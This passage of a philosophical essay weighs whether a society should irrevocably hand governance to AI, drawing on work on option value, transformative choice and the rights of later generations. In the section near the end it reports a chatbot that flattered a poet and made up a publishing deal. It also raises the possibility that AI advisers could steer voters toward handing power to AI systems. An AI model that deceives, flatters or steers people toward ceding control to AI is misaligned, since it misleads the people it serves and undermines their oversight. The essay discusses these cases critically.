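Even if no rival moves first, a society that means only to postpone a handover may never make one. Bostrom worries that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban without anyone choosing that. He compares the decision makers to a swimmer who resolves to enter cold water and keeps putting it off. The same could happen even if the decision makers are consistent. If the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, each group may prefer to wait a few more decades, and so may its successors.

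Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless delay, but that a single dominant developer or an international body could keep postponing. A strictly enforced global ban would also stop development everywhere. An agreement that stopped rivals from racing could therefore make permanent refusal more likely. If it cut the chance that a rival moved first from 30% to 5%, but created a 40% chance that nobody ever acted, people would be worse off by the calculation in the handover example. It might help if the agreement ended on a fixed date unless governments voted to renew it, because somebody would then have to defend each extension.

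A delay can also change the probability that an AI-run world would be good. If safety research raised it from 0.6 to 0.8, waiting and learning would be worth 8 instead of 6. But Bostrom warns that computer hardware and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that AI advanced explosively when the pause ended. If that lowered the probability to 0.4, waiting and learning would be worth 4, even if the offer was certain to last.

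### Irreversible losses on both sides

In Arrow and Fisher's forest problem, only clearing the forest is irreversible. Climate policy is harder because people cannot easily undo either waiting or cutting emissions. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, and a country that replaces its power stations to reduce emissions cannot get the money back if warming turns out to be mild.

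The economist Charles Kolstad analysed these two irreversibilities together in 1996. Someone who expects to learn more about the damage has a reason to emit less now, to keep open the option of a cooler climate. But she also has a reason to delay building expensive equipment that may prove unnecessary. The prospect of learning could justify either more or less prevention today. We can't tell which from theory alone, because it depends on how long the damage lasts, how much of the investment people could recover, and how likely they are to regret each choice.

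The same is true of a handover if waiting causes losses people cannot recover. Suppose that, if the AI-run world would have been good, waiting causes a lasting loss of M on top of the value of the missed period, perhaps because some people die of curable diseases. Waiting is then worth 6 − 0.6M and handing over now is worth 4, so handing over is better if M is above about 3.3. With ten periods, waiting is worth 54 − 0.6M and handing over is worth 20, so handing over is better only if M is above about 57, which is more than the value of five good periods.

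A government that wanted to justify waiting would therefore have to estimate M. It could ask how many deaths AI control would prevent that AI tools under human control would not, which is at least partly a medical and administrative question. Pointing out that a handover is irreversible wouldn't be enough, because any deaths caused by waiting would be irreversible too.

### Paying to keep doors open

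People may also wait because they are too attached to having options. In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) tested this in four experiments with a computer game. Players clicked on doors to enter rooms and earned money by clicking inside. In one version, the doors to unused rooms shrank with every click elsewhere and vanished after 15 clicks. Players spent effort and money to keep doors open even when the rooms held little interest for them, and they spent more than the rooms could earn back.

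A player might keep a door open because she wants the flexibility, or because she hates to see it disappear. The abstract of Shin's thesis, *Three essays in marketing*, reports initial evidence for the second explanation, a form of loss aversion. But the game was difficult, and some of the extra clicks may have been sensible attempts to find out which room paid best. *When to Walk Away* (Ejova, Navarro and Perfors, 2009) treats its own variant of the game as a choice between exploring further and exploiting what one already knows.

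People who faced the loss of self-government might similarly pay too much for a way back. In the handover example, a way back is worth 4, so a society that spent 6 on reserve officials would be overpaying and one that spent 1 would not. However, Shin and Ariely's players overpaid for rooms that hardly mattered to them, so their behaviour does not show that people exaggerate the value of a way out of a bad government.

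Keeping a choice open can also make people less happy with it. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) had photography students choose which of their prints to keep, and let only some of them change their minds afterwards. The students expected this to make no difference, but those who could change their minds liked their prints less. A further study found that the opportunity to change interfered with the mental processes that usually reconcile people to their decisions. In another, most participants wanted the opportunity anyway.

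If societies behave like the students, citizens might be less content during a trial of AI control than after an irrevocable handover. They might keep noticing faults in the system because they could still get rid of it. But a trial is partly meant to reveal faults, whereas the students had no reason to look for faults in their prints. Citizens who wanted the contentment of finality could have it later, by making the arrangement permanent once they had seen it work.

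### Letting a coin decide

*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) offers evidence that people are too reluctant to change their lives. In 2013, the economist Steven Levitt set up a website for people who were undecided. They chose a question, such as whether to quit a job, and the site tossed a virtual coin. Levitt surveyed them two and six months later. He had 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job, 1,686 about ending a relationship and 415 about having a child.

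The coin influenced what people did. According to the 2016 working paper of *Heads or Tails*, about 63% of those who answered the two-month survey had followed the coin, compared with the 50% expected if they had ignored it. For important decisions the figure was 56%, so people whose coin favoured a change were about 12 percentage points more likely to make one.

On important decisions, people whose coin toss came up for change were also happier on average six months later than people whose toss came up against it. If people who were evenly torn had judged their options correctly, they should have done equally well either way. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices. In a 2020 press release, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo*, he recommends that anyone who cannot decide choose the change.

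Levitt lists several reasons to be cautious about his results. His volunteers, many of whom he recruited through his own podcast and blog, were far from representative. They also reported their own happiness and may not always have told the truth. He received 13,935 completed surveys after two months but only 8,159 after six, and people whose change had gone badly might have been less willing to answer.

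The results are also hard to apply to a whole society. Levitt measured an average over thousands of people, and an average gain can include serious losses for some of them. Somebody who regrets leaving a job can look for another, with help from friends who kept theirs. A society that regretted an irrevocable handover could not try again, and if the handover covered the whole world, nobody outside it could help. Six months is also a short time to judge a change of government, since a new system might be popular at first and do its worst damage decades later. And a society could follow Levitt's rule by starting a reversible trial, which is as much of a change from human control as an irrevocable handover.

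## May some people's wish to discover decide for everyone?

A person who chooses a new life for revelation makes the discovery herself and suffers much of the harm if it goes badly. If a society hands control to AI for the same reason, some people may want the discovery while others suffer the losses or inherit the result.

### Whose discovery?

People who go through the same change don't all discover the same thing. In *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, Akhlaghi (2022) imagines two brothers, Charlie and Adam. Charlie might feel joy and unconditional love when he first holds his child, while Adam, who has a different history and temperament, might feel fear and resentment. Similarly, a judge whose court closed after a handover would learn something very different from a farm worker who no longer went hungry.

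Some discoveries are collective. When a colony becomes independent, its citizens find out together what sort of country they will make, and people might similarly want to find out what "we" would become under AI. But a citizen without this wish would go through the same change and gain nothing she wanted from it.

A majority vote does not solve this problem. Suppose that 60 of every 100 citizens value the discovery at 3 each, and that the other 40 would each lose 5 under AI government. The handover would win the vote, though its total value is 180 − 200 = −20. If the losses were only 4 each, the total would be 180 − 160 = 20, and the majority could in principle compensate everyone else and still benefit. They would have to pay in advance, because after an irrevocable handover they would no longer control the taxes or the courts.

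The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Paul might answer critics who say choosing for revelation neglects other people's interests by pointing out that any self-interested choice faces the same complaint. This is fair, since a voter who wanted AI government to get a larger pension would be neglecting others too. But she could propose larger pensions for everyone. A wish to discover is harder to offer as a public reason, especially if, as McQueen suggests, people should often justify such choices to those directly affected.

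### A right to discover

Akhlaghi asks when people may interfere in someone else's transformative choice. In one example, Jill has won a scholarship to a distant university, and Jack, her childhood sweetheart, is thinking of stopping her. Jack might think this is permissible if university would change her for the worse, if staying is in her best interests, or if staying has the higher expected value. Akhlaghi rejects all three tests because Jack can't know what university would be like for Jill, and he would have to choose arbitrarily between what she wants now and what she will want afterwards. Yet people may obviously stop a man who wants to go on a killing spree to find out what it is like, so permission to interfere cannot depend on knowing what an experience would be like for the person choosing it.

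Akhlaghi's solution is a right to revelatory autonomy, which is the moral right to decide for oneself whether to discover, through a transformative choice, how one's life will go and who one will become. He bases it on the value of self-authorship. Jill can't control who she will become at university, but she can decide for herself to find out. Others have a matching duty not to interfere, but strong enough moral reasons can outweigh it, as they do with the killer. Jack would need a much better reason to keep Jill from university than from her first cheeseburger, because university is more likely to change her core values.

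Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025) reply in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* that Akhlaghi barely argues for this right. He calls it highly plausible and names the value behind it, but that does not establish that people have it. They also think he draws its boundaries in the wrong place, because it cannot hold for many transformative choices and would hold for many choices that are unlikely to transform anyone. They accept what they regard as his main insight, that interfering in others' transformative choices is justified much less often than people suppose, but they think explaining this requires no new right.

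Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, gives a fuller argument for a right of this kind, though without answering these objections. Silver argues that self-authorship is a precondition of having values of one's own, because people with no history of shaping themselves would only be moved by urges. This explains why self-authorship matters, though a critic could still say that an ordinary right to autonomy already protects it.

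### The right to stay as one is

Even if Akhlaghi's right exists, citizens who want AI government can't easily rely on it, because they can't live in an AI-run society unless their neighbours do too. Jill, by contrast, can go to university without Jack. A man may have a right to find out what marriage is like, but that right doesn't oblige any particular woman to marry him.

Silver argues that people also have a right to decline transformative experiences and affirm who they already are. One example is Samuel, a seventeen-year-old who does well in school and whose parents want him to skip his last year and start university. Silver thinks they would wrong Samuel by forcing him to go, even if it was the smarter choice and would make him happier. If so, a society could wrong the opponents of a handover even if they ended up happier under AI. Silver adds that people may owe it to themselves not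 to change capriciously, which could count against a handover that its supporters wanted mainly out of curiosity.

This right has limits too. In the film *The Terminator*, Sarah Connor learns that humanity will need her future son to lead it in a war against intelligent machines. Silver imagines somebody demanding that she have the child, and thinks she perhaps ought to, although the demand might still wrong her. Silver also allows that people can lose the right by wronging others, as criminals and bullies do. A supporter of AI government could argue that prosperous citizens have lost their right to keep things as they are if human government is leaving others to starve. That might be a good argument, but it depends on people starving, and other people's wish to discover adds little to it.

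A more serious difficulty is that advanced AI may transform people's lives even if they keep control, and a right to decline transformation would not settle which change they should accept. Supporters of a handover could add that human governments already rule people without asking each of them. So neither right forbids every handover. But supporters of an irrevocable handover can campaign again if they lose a vote, whereas opponents who lose could not reverse the result.

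Akhlaghi's right also fits public debate badly. He counts rational persuasion as interference, and thinks it can violate the right if someone argues too early or too forcefully, or claims to know what the experience would be like for another person. This is sensible advice for Jack, but a campaigner who warns voters that they would miss having a parliament is also defending her own future. It would be strange if she had to keep quiet so that they could find out for themselves.

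### People born later

Akhlaghi discusses only transformations that people choose. According to Christ's College, Cambridge, he plans to explore unchosen ones in future work, such as those of children whose parents divorce. People born after a handover would be in a similar position. The right to revelatory autonomy would give them little help, because it concerns the choices a person actually faces. An irrevocable handover would keep them from ever facing the choice between human and AI government, so it would not violate their right if that right is read literally.

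Silver's right could even count against them. It protects the self that a person has made through earlier autonomous choices, and Silver accepts that people who have only just become autonomous have a weaker claim to it. Someone who grew up under AI government would have formed her values there, so if a few of her contemporaries wanted to restore self-government, she could object that they had no right to transform her.

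We can therefore better explain what later people lose by looking at their options, which depend on what the first generation does. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall discusses the range of options that autonomy requires, and argues that an environment that supports autonomy has a conservative side, which is in tension with welcoming technological change.

| What the first generation does | What it can discover | What people born later can decide |
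|---|---|---|
| Hands over control irrevocably | The change, and life with no way back | Nothing about who governs |
| Starts a trial and keeps the way back open | The change, and life under AI | Whether to continue |
| Keeps control and leaves the matter open | Life with advanced AI under human government | Whether to hand over, if the offer lasts |
| Binds its successors never to hand over | The same | Nothing about a handover, but everything else |

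A trial that lasts for generations also leaves people with nothing to compare it to, because they can read about parliaments but have never lived under one with real power. By Paul's argument, returning to self-government would be a transformative choice for them, and they might want to make it to discover what governing themselves is like. An irrevocable handover would prevent that. Its supporters are therefore in an awkward position if they say that curiosity about a new form of life is a good enough reason to change who governs, because they would act on that reason once and stop everyone after them from acting on it. Someone who wants the discovery only for herself isn't being inconsistent, but her wish doesn't give her a way to justify the handover to her grandchildren.

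Later generations might not want to change anything. Suppose each generation has a 30% chance of wanting self-government back. If the generations decide independently, the chance that at least one of the next five will want it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If children nearly always agree with their parents, the chance is closer to 30%.

Parfit's non-identity problem raises a different doubt about whether later people could complain. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a parent can implant one of two embryos and picks the one with a genetic defect that will cause monthly migraines. It is hard to say whom the parent has harmed, because the child with the migraines would otherwise never have existed. A handover would likewise affect who met whom and when they had children. After a few generations, probably nobody alive would have existed without it, so people whose lives were worth living could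 not say that it had made them worse off. But the parent's choice still looks wrong, which suggests that a choice can be wrong without making any particular person worse off. If a choice can't be wrong in that way, later people could not complain about a refusal to hand over control either, however much happier an AI-run society would have been.

### Every generation closes doors

A good reply to this concern for later options is that every generation makes irreversible choices for the next. Farming allowed populations to grow until most people could no longer go back to hunting and gathering, and later generations had no say in it. Parents choose their children's first language. If it were wrong to close any option for people not yet born, hardly anything would be permissible. Keeping human control would also be wrong if it deprived them of medicines or wealth they could have had.

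Sometimes people cannot leave the choice to those it will affect most. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses parents who must decide whether their deaf child should have a cochlear implant. Surgeons ideally operate before the child is three, so the parents have to choose between two very different lives on the child's behalf. A person who grows up in one of those lives can't assign a subjective value to the other, just as people born under AI government could not assign one to self-government. But a society does not normally have to decide whether to accept AI government while its children are small. If it keeps control, they can usually decide for themselves later, unless the offer expires.

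Losing collective control is different from losing one occupation or one landscape, because people use that control to respond to other losses. A country that regrets damming its rivers can protect the rest, but people who regretted an irrevocable handover could not even change the rules they lived under. This matters more than the number of options people would have. People born into a rich AI-run society might have many more choices than people today about where to live, what to study and how long to stay alive, and somebody who cares mainly about private life could reasonably think this a good exchange for a vote. The loss of control is still a strong reason against an irrevocable handover, though not a decisive one if human control would probably end in disaster.

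### When AI helps to present the choice

Citizens considering a handover would probably ask AI systems what to expect, and the answers could make the choice look more familiar than it is. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026), a philosophical preprint, describes how this might happen to people and groups. It takes the term "opting" from Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006), which suggests that decision theory works only for ordinary, middle-sized decisions, just as Newtonian physics works for middle-sized objects but not for the very small or the very large.

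In Ji's terms, people opt when they confront a major and often irreversible change and adopt it as their own. They convert when something coerces them into new values, and they drift when inertia or circumstance carries them into a new life. The illusion of opting occurs when people seem to make a meaningful choice but are really converting or drifting. In a referendum on AI control, some of the majority might opt, while others might drift into voting yes because every AI system they consulted recommended it. Those who lost the vote would undergo something closer to conversion.

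One of Ji's examples is a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months, a chatbot praised the poems and claimed to be negotiating a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan. It gave him a place to meet an agent, who never came. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation.

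The guard's chatbot invented facts, but Ji thinks that even useful predictions can mislead people about such a decision, because AI can make radical uncertainty look like "ordinary uncertainty". A system can estimate a student's chance of finding work after a computer science degree, but not what it will mean to become the person who lives that life. It might likewise predict that 90% of citizens would be satisfied five years after a handover. Even if the forecast were right, citizens could not learn from it whether they wanted to become people whom such a life would satisfy. The 0.6 chance of a good AI-run world in the handover example is invented, and anyone who took it for an estimate would be misled in the same way.

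Ji's argument is conceptual and does not show how often AI advice has this effect. Ji also sets a demanding standard for genuine opting. Many voters have followed parties or newspapers into irreversible decisions they did not fully understand, and it would be odd to call all of those votes illusions. Ji accepts that families, teachers and markets always shape what people aspire to, but sees a particular danger in AI because it can turn the slow, uncertain process of forming aims into a finished plan. In a handover, the systems giving the advice might also be candidates for the power being handed over, a danger Ji does not discuss.

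Ji recommends that AI systems acknowledge what they cannot predict and that institutions keep alternatives visible before people make an irreversible choice. If a recommended path fails, institutions should also give people second chances and help them return to paths they had given up. A university could do this for a student who regretted her degree, but after an irrevocable handover of control to AI, people could not ensure that anyone did it for them.
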